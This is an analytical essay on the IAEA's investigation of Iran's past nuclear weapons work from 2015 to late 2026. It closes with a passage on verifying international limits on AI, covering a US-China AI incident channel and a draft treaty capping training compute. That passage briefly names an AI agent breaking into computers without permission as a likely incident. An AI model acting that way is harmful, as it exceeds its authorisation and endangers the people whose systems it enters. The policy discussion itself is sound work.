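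The finding means that the gap was not evidence of missing uranium, though some could still have been missing. Member states had also told the Agency that kilograms of uranium metal were available to the AMAD Plan but had not been used. The Agency replied that any such quantity would also have fallen within the uncertainties. Since the accounts could not distinguish a loss of nearly 20 kg from measurement error, they could not reveal a loss of two or three, and so neither supported nor contradicted the claim. The issue of undeclared material came back after 2018.

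The Agency was similarly careful about weapon components, and was less willing than in 2011 to assert that Iran had obtained weapons development information from the smuggling network. The main part of the 2011 report had listed this acquisition among the activities that the Agency's information indicated. In 2015 the Agency wrote that Iran "may have received" such information, and that it had found no activities that could be "directly traced" to that information. Engineers could, however, use a design without leaving a direct trace.

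### The accident lists

Iran gave its fullest answers on detonators. In 2014 it said that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators for conventional explosives, and that further work from 2002 had succeeded. It showed the Agency a video of experiments, which it linked to its aerospace industry.

Preventing accidents is a good reason to change detonators, and the Agency could check Iran's claim that this was its motive by examining the accidents. On 20 May 2014 Iran supplied a list of five. The Agency found that they did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. On 15 October 2015, the final day for activities under the Road-map, Iran supplied six more. All six were described as explosive accidents from the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

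Iran first produced a list of accidents that did not fit and then, seventeen months later, another that mostly did. Accidental explosions could have prompted the programme even if the records were untidy, but the officials who made the decision would probably have had a list of them at the time. The two lists look more like a search for supporting examples than a record of the original decision, though the Agency did not say so.

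Iran's other explanation was that the oil and gas industry had identified a need for such detonators around 2007. The Agency accepted that this use was "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices". But a need identified in 2007 cannot explain work done several years earlier, and the Agency noted that Iran had not explained what the intelligence described for 2000 to 2003. The Agency probably meant the equipment for firing several detonators together, since a safety programme would not obviously need that.

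In its conclusion the Agency nonetheless moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In 2011 it had said that such detonators had few non-nuclear uses, and Kelley had objected. It now acknowledged "a growing use" of them for civilian and conventional military purposes. This makes mere possession of the technology less suspicious, although growing use in 2015 does not show that such uses were common in 2002.

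### The experiment at "Marivan"

The Agency corrected its earlier account of where the large explosive experiment reported for 2003 took place. The annex had placed such experiments "in the region of Marivan", in western Iran. After reassessing the information, the Agency wrote that the experiment had taken place at a location called "Marivan", not in the region of that name.

Changing a few words could have sent an inspector to a different part of the country. It also meant that Iran might have been telling the truth when it denied conducting an experiment in the region, even if it had conducted one somewhere else. The Agency did not say where the location was, or explain whether a member state had given it the wrong place or its own staff had misread a name. It had given the Board a precise geographical claim without checking it well enough, and Iran had been answering the wrong claim for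 four years.

In its later reply, Iran treated the correction as confirmation that no experiment had happened. It quoted only part of the sentence, replacing the words that placed the experiment at a location called "Marivan" with an ellipsis, and inserted the word "alleged" before "experiment". The Agency had in fact become more definite. In the sentence about the location, it treated the experiment as having happened, although everything it cited for the experiment still came from member states.

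Iran substantially changed its account of the explosive initiation system. In May 2008 it had called the subject incomprehensible and said it had done no such work. In 2015 it told the Agency that it had needed the technology for a conventional military purpose since the mid-1990s and had begun putting it into operation in 2007. Iranian officials showed the Agency's experts examples of one device, several of which had been filled with explosives and fired. They also said Iran had studied a cylindrical arrangement, but still denied any work on the hemispherical one that would suit a nuclear weapon.

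The admission is good evidence that Iran had the general technology, because it contradicted Iran's earlier statements. But it does not establish that the 2003 experiment took place. Iran could have developed the system for conventional munitions and falsely denied it in 2008 to protect a military secret. The Agency kept its conclusion within this evidence, assessing only that the technology had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device and to "a small number of alternative applications".

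Iran also confirmed that the foreign expert had been in the country, but said he was there from 1996 to 2001, whereas the Agency had earlier written that he stayed until "about 2002". Iran repeated that he had come to make nanodiamonds. If he left in 2001, he was gone at least a year before the experiment in which his work supposedly helped.

### Modelling and the neutron initiator

The Agency made its firmest finding against Iran on computer modelling. It assessed that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Iran had told the Agency that it had never done such studies. The modelling is also the only weapon-specific activity after 2003 that the Agency affirmed as its own assessment, so the claim that some work continued depends heavily on it.

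Part of the support was more intelligence, which the Agency found consistent with what it already had. Another part came from Iranian scientific publications, in which the Agency noted similarities to the studies that member states had supplied, including matching passages of text and some matching dimensions and other parameters. When the Agency asked about the papers on neutrons, Iran replied that they came from one researcher's doctoral work, and in April 2015 it showed the Agency his thesis.

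Matching text is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it has two possible explanations. The same researchers may have written both the papers and the secret studies, or someone may have forged the studies from the papers. Dates could help show which is right. If an intelligence service had a study before the matching paper was published, a forger could hardly have copied it from the paper. If the study surfaced afterwards, the match would prove much less. The Agency gave no dates for the papers or the studies, and it did not mention the diagram in which outsiders had found an error in 2012.

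The IAEA qualified the finding in its final assessment, calling the calculations "incomplete and fragmented" and noting that some modelling of explosives also served conventional weapons. The calculations might be fragmentary because Iran did only a little work or because intelligence services had obtained only some of it.

The Agency wrote that, before the Road-map began, it had assessed one indicator of neutron initiator manufacture as "weaker than previously considered". It gave no reason and did not identify the indicator. The indicator was probably not the four-year plan that ElBaradei had distrusted, because the Agency described that plan separately, as a programme to validate a design. Iran denied all work on initiators of this kind, and on 9 October 2015 it showed inspectors neutron research at an institution that used different equipment.

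The Agency then drew no conclusion about the neutron initiator. The initiator and procurement are the only two of the twelve areas without individual findings in its overall assessment. The timing also suggests that the Agency gave little weight to the intelligence on the four-year plan. A programme that began around 2006 would have run to about 2010, yet the Agency reported no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. The dates are too approximate to prove that it had rejected the plan. But in 2011 the plan had been one of only three dated items for the years after 2003, and the Agency should have told the Board how it now assessed that intelligence.

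### The workshops

The Agency could check the alleged studies documentation against physical evidence at the three civilian workshops named in the missile papers. It had first asked to see them in 2008. On 30 September 2015 Iran showed it short videos of all three. One had gone out of business, and Iran had filmed it only from outside. Agency staff visited the other two on 15 October.

Agency inspectors verified that the workshops they visited were those in the documents, and found their features and capabilities consistent with the descriptions. The Agency had already written in 2011 that the workshops were known to exist, so the new finding was the match in capabilities. Whoever wrote the documents knew something about what these businesses could do, and a forger would have needed a source of commercial information in Iran to learn it.

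The 2015 test came too late to show what the workshops had made in 2002 and 2003. A visit in 2008 might have found former employees, order books or leftover parts, but the Agency did not report finding any of these in 2015. An ordinary metal workshop would match an accurate description whether or not it had ever made a part for a missile's payload.

### From "information indicates" to "the Agency assesses"

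In 2011 the Agency made its accusations by writing that "the information indicates that Iran has carried out" certain activities. It was reporting what the evidence pointed to, and it separately judged the information to be "overall, credible". In its main findings in 2015, the Agency wrote that it "assesses" something to be so. An assessment is a judgement for which the Agency itself takes responsibility, and it can be wrong even if the Agency reported every source accurately.

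The Agency's wording varied with the type of finding. It restated the old allegations in the past tense, as what information "indicated" before November 2011. It used "verified" or "established" for things its staff had seen, such as the workshops and the absence of the cylinder from the building at Parchin. It wrote that it had found "no indications" regarding the smuggling network's designs or an undeclared fuel cycle. For work after 2009 and the diversion of nuclear material, it wrote "no credible indications", so it may have received indications it did not believe.

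The Agency's final assessment claimed less than its 2011 report. The Agency assessed that "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" took place in Iran before the end of 2003 as a coordinated effort, and that some activities took place afterwards. It also assessed that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and gaining some relevant technical competences and capabilities. The 2011 report had listed work on an indigenous weapon design, including testing of components, and had warned that some activities might still be going on.

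The Agency did not explain why its description had changed. A large explosive experiment and prototype missile parts seem to go beyond feasibility studies, though the Agency may have counted them as technical competences or come to doubt them. It also did not list which activities belonged to the coordinated effort, so readers cannot tell whether the missile studies were included. As in 2011, it did not grade likelihood, so "assesses" could mean anything from probable to nearly certain.

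The Agency had judged in 2011 that the missile documentation was "not likely" to be a forgery. In its 2015 assessment it neither repeated nor withdrew that judgment, and it mentioned authenticity only in connection with the samples from Parchin. It kept the name "alleged studies documentation" and recalled that it had found the information behind the annex credible overall. It again attributed intelligence to "Member States" or "a Member State" without naming them.

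In late November, Amano warned that the report would "not be black and white", as The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* recorded. On 15 December he told the Board that the Agency could not reconstruct every detail but could assess "the whole picture", according to the IAEA. He said it had clearly answered whether Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive device and whether it was still doing so. Both descriptions are fair, because the answers were fairly clear for the programme as a whole but much less so for most of the twelve areas.

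### The Board closes its consideration

On the day Amano spoke, the Board adopted by consensus the resolution that the six governments had drafted, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The resolution "notes" the final assessment without endorsing or rejecting it. It also notes that all the activities in the Road-map were carried out on schedule, and "further notes that this closes the Board's consideration of this item".

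"This" most naturally refers to the completion of the Road-map. Iran had answered letters, attended meetings and admitted visitors by the agreed dates, so the Board stopped considering the matter. The Board did not conclude that Iran's answers were true or decide whether the work before 2004 had broken any obligation. The vague wording probably helped the Board reach consensus, because governments that disagreed about Iran's past work could still agree that it had completed the Road-map.

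The Board also decided that its twelve resolutions on Iran since 2003 would end once the Agency verified that Iran had taken the first nuclear steps required by the deal. Amano confirmed that it had in the IAEA's *January 2016 Board Report* (2016), dated 16 January. The end of the resolutions soon affected what the public could learn. When a journalist asked in March why the Agency's reports on Iran had become less detailed, Amano answered that the resolutions behind the earlier reports were "gone", according to Iran Watch's *IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano Comments on IAEA's Reporting Requirements on Iran* (2016).

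The resolution told the Director General to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds to believe there was an issue of concern. Ensher stressed that nothing in the resolution stopped the Agency from pursuing new information, particularly about weaponization.

### Iran's reply

Under the Road-map, Iran was to assess the report in writing. It did so in a note of 7 January 2016, which the IAEA published in French as *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). Iran quoted about a dozen findings with approval, including those on the uranium salts, the laboratory discrepancy and the lack of diverted material. It totally rejected the findings that there had been an organisational structure and a coordinated effort. It wrote that any research on technology with both civilian and military uses had always served peaceful or conventional purposes, and that the NPT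 did not forbid such research. It also thought the Agency should have concluded that there were no credible indications of weapons work in any year, not just after 2009.

Iran added that a coordinated effort and a well-established structure had existed, but in foreign agencies, and cited Operation Merlin as its example, which the Agency had not mentioned in its assessment. The argument is clever but incomplete, because planting false designs in Iran is different from forging the documents in the Agency's file.

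Iran's politicians were less consistent. President Hassan Rouhani said the Agency and the Board had admitted that Iran never left its peaceful path, though neither had done so. The speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, said the Agency had found that Iran "did some research on that", meaning nuclear weapons, and that "there is nothing wrong" with it. He did not quite concede the finding, but his defence would make sense even if it were true, whereas the official reply denied it.

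American officials stretched the findings the other way. Ensher told the Board that some weapons-related activities continued "until at least 2009", wording that suggests the work went on longer. The Agency had found no credible indications of such activities after 2009.

### Two charges against the closing

David Albright's institute thought the Board had closed the file for the sake of the deal. *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) reported the institute's complaint that Iran's cooperation "was certainly not sufficient". In a longer comment, the institute argued that denials should not count as cooperation, just as they would not for a defendant in a criminal case, and that the truth was probably "far more extensive" than the Agency had described.

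The decision to close the issue was clearly political, since the governments had promised the resolution before Iran answered any questions under the Road-map. Iran also gave no clarification on its explosives research and refused to discuss related work on metals and modelling. The Agency's findings are harder to explain by politics, because a Secretariat that only wanted to help the deal along would not have contradicted Iran on modelling, the organisation of the work and Parchin. The Agency might have obtained more answers with more time, but it had obtained very few in seven years without a deadline.

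The institute's claim about the true extent of the work was a guess in 2015. It could be right, because a state that hides things has probably hidden more than inspectors found. But the missing answers do not show how much more there was.

Others thought the deal made a full confession unnecessary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, argued that the deal's monitoring would work "regardless of whether or not Iran admits" to its past. This argument is persuasive for enrichment plants, where inspectors can count the equipment and output, but less so for weaponization, because knowing who did the earlier work, and where, would help inspectors recognise a revival.

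Other critics made the opposite charge, that the Agency should never have opened the case. Salehi called it a "fabricated case" that would now be closed forever. A LobeLog article declared in its headline that most of the claims about military dimensions were groundless, and objected that the Agency had described Iran's behaviour in gratuitously negative terms. The critics could point to the flawed uranium design, the weaker initiator evidence, the misplaced experiment and the areas where nothing new had emerged. These were failures of the 2011 annex, and they came to light because the Agency re-examined its own claims.

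The final assessment does not show that the Agency was wrong to question Iran. Iran confirmed much of the information about the organisations involved only under questioning, and it did not acknowledge until 2015 that it had developed an initiation technology it had claimed in 2008 not to understand. All of that work may have been for conventional weapons, as Iran said, but the Agency could not have considered that explanation if it had accepted the original denial.

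## Later evidence and findings, 2018–2026

Just over two years after the Board closed its consideration of Iran's past work, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse on the outskirts of Tehran. The break-in took place on a January night in 2018, according to *Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019), a notice from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington. On 30 April, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had taken part of a secret archive on Iran's nuclear weapons programme.

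*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), a report by a group from Harvard's Belfer Center, put the material taken from the archive at about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the archive. The alleged studies documentation was about a thousand pages, and the Agency had never named who supplied it. Israel, by contrast, identified itself as the source of the archive material and gave full copies to the Agency, the United States, Britain and France.

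Israel had less to lose by disclosing what it had taken than an intelligence service usually does, because Iran would have noticed the theft anyway. But the Harvard group suggests that Netanyahu's speech may have warned Iran that Israel also knew about a second warehouse. Satellite images show that Iran removed a large amount of material from that warehouse in the months after the speech. IAEA inspectors reportedly got there in 2019, when most of the contents had gone.

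On 1 May 2018, the day after the announcement, the IAEA (2018) issued a statement that did not mention the archive. The Agency repeated its 2015 conclusions, including that there were no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009, and added that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it publicly. Lazaroff (2018), in *Nuclear watchdog*, reported this in the Jerusalem Post under a headline about the lack of proof of bomb work after 2009. The statement restated the Agency's old position and did not assess the new evidence, since nobody could have assessed a collection of that size overnight.

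It also said that the Board had closed the issue "based on the Director General's report". The 2015 resolution had only noted that report.

### What outside readers saw

The Harvard group travelled to Israel in January 2019. Intelligence officials briefed its members, showed them copies of archive documents and a few originals, and gave them copies of selected papers. The group acknowledged that it had not seen the whole archive, included no authentication expert and nobody who read Farsi, and could not tell whether other papers might clear Iran of some of the accusations. It still thought that the documents' scope, detail and consistency with the public record made "a convincing case that the archive is real".

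The collection's agreement with the public record is weaker evidence of its authenticity than it seems, because much of that record came from the 2011 annex. The annex relied on intelligence, and a forger working in 2017 could have used it as a guide. The collection's size is better evidence. The Agency had argued that a large file is hard to forge, and that argument is stronger here because the collection is a hundred times as large and includes photographs and videos, which must match real places and people.

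David Albright's institute also obtained documents from the archive and published a series of studies on them. One of these, *The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2019), treated the archive as an authentic record of Iran's past work on a weapon. Heinonen had presented the first collection to Iran in 2008, when he was the Agency's head of safeguards.

Iran said the archive was a fabrication. In a statement that the Harvard group quotes, its mission to the United Nations called it "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave sensitive information in a random warehouse. An ordinary warehouse is a fairly good place to hide files from inspectors who know the official sites, though it is a strange place to store state secrets. Israeli officials said the files were in shipping containers on trailers, ready to move, and that few Iranian officials knew about them.

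Outsiders still cannot check most of the collection. Some prominent Israelis proposed putting it all on the internet, but the Harvard group advised against this because the collection contains detailed weapon designs. That is a good reason to withhold drawings, and it will not weaken with time, as the need to protect a source might. But it does not justify withholding budgets, letters or minutes of meetings. ElBaradei made the same distinction in 2008, when he asked for the release of papers that posed no proliferation risk.

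### Where the archive differs from the earlier findings

The archive covers much of the same ground as the 2011 annex, including the AMAD Plan, the halt of late 2003 and preparations for an underground test. Comparing individual documents would be more useful than this general likeness. If the archive contains the original of Fakhrizadeh's letter of March 2003, for example, an examiner could look for the seals and markings that Iran found missing from the first collection. The Agency has access to both collections but does not appear to have published such a comparison. A match would be less convincing to anyone who suspects, as Porter does, that Israel wrote the first collection.

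The archive's main addition is evidence about who authorised the work. The Agency's 2011 report named no political leader. The Harvard group describes an approved and budgeted plan to make five nuclear weapons and test one underground, and at least one document records a committee's approval. The group lists Mohammad Khatami, then president, and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president, among the committee's members. But it notes that the document does not name the members, so the evidence against the two men is their membership of the committee rather than a signature.

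The group also wrote that the Agency's 2015 assessment, that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and some technical capabilities, "was not correct". According to the group, Iran had finished a weapon design by the time the work halted in 2003 and was preparing to manufacture, although production of the nuclear material had barely started. The group was more careful in its next sentence, where it attributed this to the documents "as presented and assessed by Israeli officials". Its criticism of the Agency is therefore firmer than its evidence supports, since it had seen a selection of documents made by one side.

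The Harvard group's account also conflicts with the Agency's conclusion that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. According to the group, the programme's leaders held a series of meetings at which they divided the remaining research into work they could do openly, under civilian explanations, and work they would have to hide. This suggests coordination, at least at the start. However, the documents mostly end in the mid-2000s and cannot show how long the arrangement lasted.

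*The Iran nuclear archive*, a later journal version by Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, added that Iran had received help from a number of foreign scientists and had access to several foreign weapon designs. In 2015 the Agency had said only that Iran "may have received" design information from the smuggling network.

### Uranium at three sites

All of this still depended on documents Israel had selected. The investigation changed when inspectors took samples at places where Iran had declared no nuclear activity.

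In 2019 the Agency sent Iran questions about possible undeclared material and activities. It acted under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which Iran had applied provisionally since January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it gave Iran the detailed information behind its requests. Iran disputes this, but the Agency was at least no longer asking Iran to respond to slides that it could not copy.

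The questions concerned four locations. The Agency has not explained which document led it to which location, and not every lead came from the archive. Netanyahu had pointed to the second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, in a speech to the United Nations in September 2018. The Harvard group saw no evidence about the warehouse beyond that speech.

Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a site the Agency calls "Marivan" in 2020. They found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran had at first blocked access to the two sites visited in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is boosting its enriched uranium stockpile, UN watchdog says*. The fourth location was Lavisan-Shian, the former military research centre in Tehran that Iran had cleared in 2003 and 2004. The Agency did not go back there because little remained to sample.

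Inspectors found processed uranium at all three of these places that they sampled, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the claims about them were invented. A forger could describe a uranium plant in a document but could not leave uranium at the site without going there. The result also did not depend on the supplier's honesty, because inspectors collected the samples themselves, whereas Iranian technicians had done the swiping at Parchin.

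A claim that exists only in documents, such as the one about the missile's payload, is much harder to test. Inspectors had seen the workshops named in the missile papers, but they could not check a drawing by sampling dust.

Finding uranium also largely removed Joyner's legal objection to the inquiry, because undeclared uranium is clearly within the Agency's remit whatever Iran meant to do with it.

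The particles show that uranium, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at a site, but they do not prove everything the documents allege. They do not show who had approved a weapons programme or whether Iran had completed a design.

### Iran's explanations

Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, tyres and scrap, and said that tenants had routinely moved containers there. In a note published in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), Iran called sabotage the most probable explanation for the particles. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it said that the security authorities had found further clues and that documents could follow "in due course".

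Sabotage is conceivable, because Israeli agents had already shown that they could enter a guarded secret site in Tehran and remove truckloads of its contents, so presumably they could also have left something behind. But the saboteurs would have had to contaminate more than one site with material that matched the account in the documents. The Agency reported that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as material from the Tehran laboratory where it had long been trying to account for uranium metal. Iran answered that nobody had told it of any such match. Its stronger objection was that the Agency could not explain some enriched particles at Turquzabad either.

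The Agency believed that Iran had run a small uranium conversion plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. Iran said that the site had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, when the business proved uneconomic. Inspectors found uranium at the site but no trace of sodium sulphate. Iran replied, correctly, that this did not prove there had never been any sodium sulphate there, but the reply did not explain the uranium.

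The Agency also thought that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. Iran objected that this relied on a single poor satellite image and that thousands of similar containers move around the country. The criticism of the image is fair, but the case for a link is stronger if the contamination at the two sites also matches. Iran did not address that comparison in its reply.

In 2015, the Agency corrected the location of the 2003 explosive experiment but did not say where "Marivan" was. In its 2025 reply, Iran placed the site's bunker at Abadeh, in the south of the country, hundreds of kilometres from the region of Marivan. This partly explains the original mistake, since "Marivan" referred to a real site outside that region.

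Iran said that the bunker stood at a disused mine where it had destroyed old munitions, and that scavengers had torn down an abandoned building nearby for its iron. It also said that photographs from Israel of neutron detectors at the site were unreliable. The uranium particles do not show what was exploded there, so they cannot settle the dispute. The Agency stopped listing Marivan as an outstanding issue but, according to Iran's 2024 note, also reported that its assessment of the activities there "remains unchanged".

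### The report of 31 May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of whether Iran had possessed or used undeclared nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, delivered it on 31 May 2025. In June, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* gave the assessment's main conclusion, that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and other possible locations had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, and that some of the activities had used undeclared material.

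*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarised the details site by site. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* highlighted a finding in Iran's favour, that there were no credible indications of such a programme still under way. The table compares the conclusions with those of 2015.

| Question | 2015 conclusion | 2025 conclusion | Do they conflict? |
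|---|---|---|---|
| Did Iran have undeclared material? | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late | Iran failed to declare material and activities at three locations | Yes, though the Agency had new evidence |
| Did the old programme use it? | No credible indications of diverted material in connection with weapons work | Some activities used undeclared material | Partly; "diverted" may mean only declared material |
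| Was the work organised? | A coordinated effort before the end of 2003 | A structured programme until the early 2000s | No |
| How far did it go? | Feasibility studies and certain capabilities | Four tests of full-scale implosion systems in 2003, according to Albright and colleagues | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| Did Iran make neutron initiators? | No conclusion | Yes, in 2003, according to Albright and colleagues | No; this fills a gap |
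| Was uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory? | The difference was within measurement uncertainty | Some material is still unaccounted for | Yes |
| What happened later? | No credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009 | No credible indications of a current structured programme; Iran kept material or equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 | No |

When the Agency reported "no indications" in 2015, it was describing what it knew then, and new samples could prove that statement wrong without showing that the Agency had been careless. The judgement that the work had gone no further than feasibility studies is harder to excuse, because the Agency already had reports of a large explosive experiment.

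The 2025 report never names the AMAD Plan. Albright and colleagues complain that it covers four sites and omits most of the fifteen or so others in the archive. The report covers those four because the Board's request concerned nuclear material. This focus also kept the report close to evidence that the Agency could test. The findings on initiators and explosive tests went beyond such evidence, and the sampling supports them only indirectly.

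Iran argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015 and could not reopen them. But the closing resolution had told the Director General to report any new concern, and uranium at undeclared sites was one. Iran's complaint about procedure was stronger. It said that the claims about neutron initiators, uranium cylinders at Varamin and the link between Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian were new to it, and that the Agency had published them without first discussing them with Iran. If so, Iran had less chance to answer than in 2015, when the Agency sent it written questions on each of the twelve areas.

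According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency obtained conclusive evidence that Iran possessed confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare answers to fit, which makes questioning it a weaker test. The discovery also gives governments a reason to hesitate before sharing intelligence with the Agency, since they depend on it to keep their secrets, above all from Iran.

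### The missing uranium metal

The Agency changed its finding on the laboratory discrepancy, although the original measurement stayed the same. In 2014 it had judged that a shortfall of 19.8 kg was within the uncertainty of the accounts. It later assessed that experiments at the laboratory had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, some of which went into neutron initiators, according to Albright and colleagues.

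The two statements are compatible, because a loss of about 10 kg could easily go unnoticed in accounts too imprecise to reveal one of 19.8 kg. In 2024 Iran nevertheless quoted the 2014 result as if it had shown that no metal was missing.

The intelligence about uranium metal had also changed by 2025. Before the 2015 report, member states had told the Agency that the AMAD Plan had access to kilograms of uranium metal but had not used it. The 2025 report states that uranium metal was used at least twice in 2003. Either the earlier information was wrong or it concerned different metal.

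The question had come up again when Iran dissolved the laboratory's uranium waste at its Esfahan conversion plant and recovered less than expected. Iran blamed impurities in what it called "dirty waste", and said the Agency had first claimed a much larger shortfall than it later accepted. Iran then corrected its accounts. Iran says the Agency called the discrepancy "resolved" in one report of February 2024 and "rectified" in another the same day, then reissued the reports without a formal correction. In May the Agency asked Iran to re-evaluate the original experiments.

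A correction to the accounting records can settle how much material arrived at Esfahan without settling how much the laboratory once made, so the Agency may have had a good reason to prefer the narrower word. But it should have announced the change. Iran presented the episode as proof of political pressure. An unannounced change of wording cannot prove such pressure, though it does lead people to suspect it.

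### Non-compliance and the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), based this finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon. The Board postponed deciding when to report to the Security Council.

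The resolution also stated that the Agency could not verify "that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. This statement does not accuse Iran of diversion. Iran had pointed out that the Agency's annual report for 2024 found Iran's declared material still in peaceful use. Both statements can be true because the annual finding covered only declared material.

Israel attacked Iran the next day. The attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities lasted until 24 June and included US strikes on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Iran accused the Agency of helping both countries. Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred*, reports that Grossi "vigorously" rejected this and said nobody could believe that an Agency report would set off military action.

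An operation of that size takes more than a night to prepare, so planning must have begun before the resolution. The resolution and the report of 31 May could still have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. Establishing whether they did would take evidence of how the Israeli and American governments made their decisions, not just the dates. Grossi can speak for the Agency's intentions, but not for how other governments used its findings.

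Iran's accusation also combines claims that need different evidence. The Agency almost certainly used Israeli intelligence, since Israel gave it the archive and, according to Iran's reply, the report listed third parties among its sources. Iran's claim that Israel fabricated the whole case is difficult to reconcile with the uranium particles. To show that the Agency helped the attackers, Iran would need more than the Agency's use of Israeli documents, such as proof that inspectors had passed on what they saw.

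Even so, the Agency's position had become more awkward than in 2011. The governments that supplied evidence in 2011 wanted sanctions or diplomatic pressure on Iran. In 2025 Israel, the best-known supplier, was at war with Iran within two weeks of the report. Even a fair assessment of Israel's documents could not prevent Iranians from seeing the file as preparation for the attack. Radio Farda's *گروسی* reported in December that Iranian officials had repeatedly blamed Grossi's report for the West's harder line.

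### Access up to late 2026

Iran suspended cooperation after the war, and the inspectors left. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 was supposed to bring them back, but by the end of October Iran had let them return only to some sites and kept them out of the three the United States had bombed. In a letter of 2 February 2026, which Newsday quotes, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. By then inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once.

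Four days later the Agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Agency asked for an inspection, and Iran repeated its earlier position (IAEA, 2026). The Agency did not need an intelligence service's permission to use these images, but the presence of vehicles does not show whether anyone has moved the uranium.

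A second war began on 28 February, with further American and Israeli strikes on nuclear facilities. Grossi said in Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls* that even during the ceasefire that followed, inspectors could work only at places Tehran had chosen. Such visits help check those places, but a state with something to hide would direct inspectors away from it.

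In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the Agency said it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. This gap is more serious than the one in the 2025 resolution, when the Agency could account for declared material but was worried about undeclared material. It now cannot account for either. Its last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg on the day the first attacks began.

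Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the inability to verify is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. Grossi told the Board in November that the Agency had lost track of the enriched uranium about 18 months earlier. In October he had said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see those plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

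The Agency has never inspected the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when Israel attacked. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

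## What follows for an AI body that relies on national intelligence

An international body that could judge whether a state or company had broken an agreed limit on AI has only been proposed. The United States and China, the two leading developers, have agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, as a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". The wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) does not limit either country's AI work or let one inspect the other.

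The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said one likely trigger was an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) getting into computers in either country without permission. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship allows.

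A channel like this is suited to reporting accidents, which both sides want to hear about. It would do little to expose a secret project, because the government running the project would have to report itself.

### Intelligence in the proposals

A limit on AI would probably apply to training, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, so an agreement can cap the computing used in a single training run and try to keep track of the chips.

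*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI much more capable than people would wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be kept in a monitored facility. A Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, takes the main decisions.

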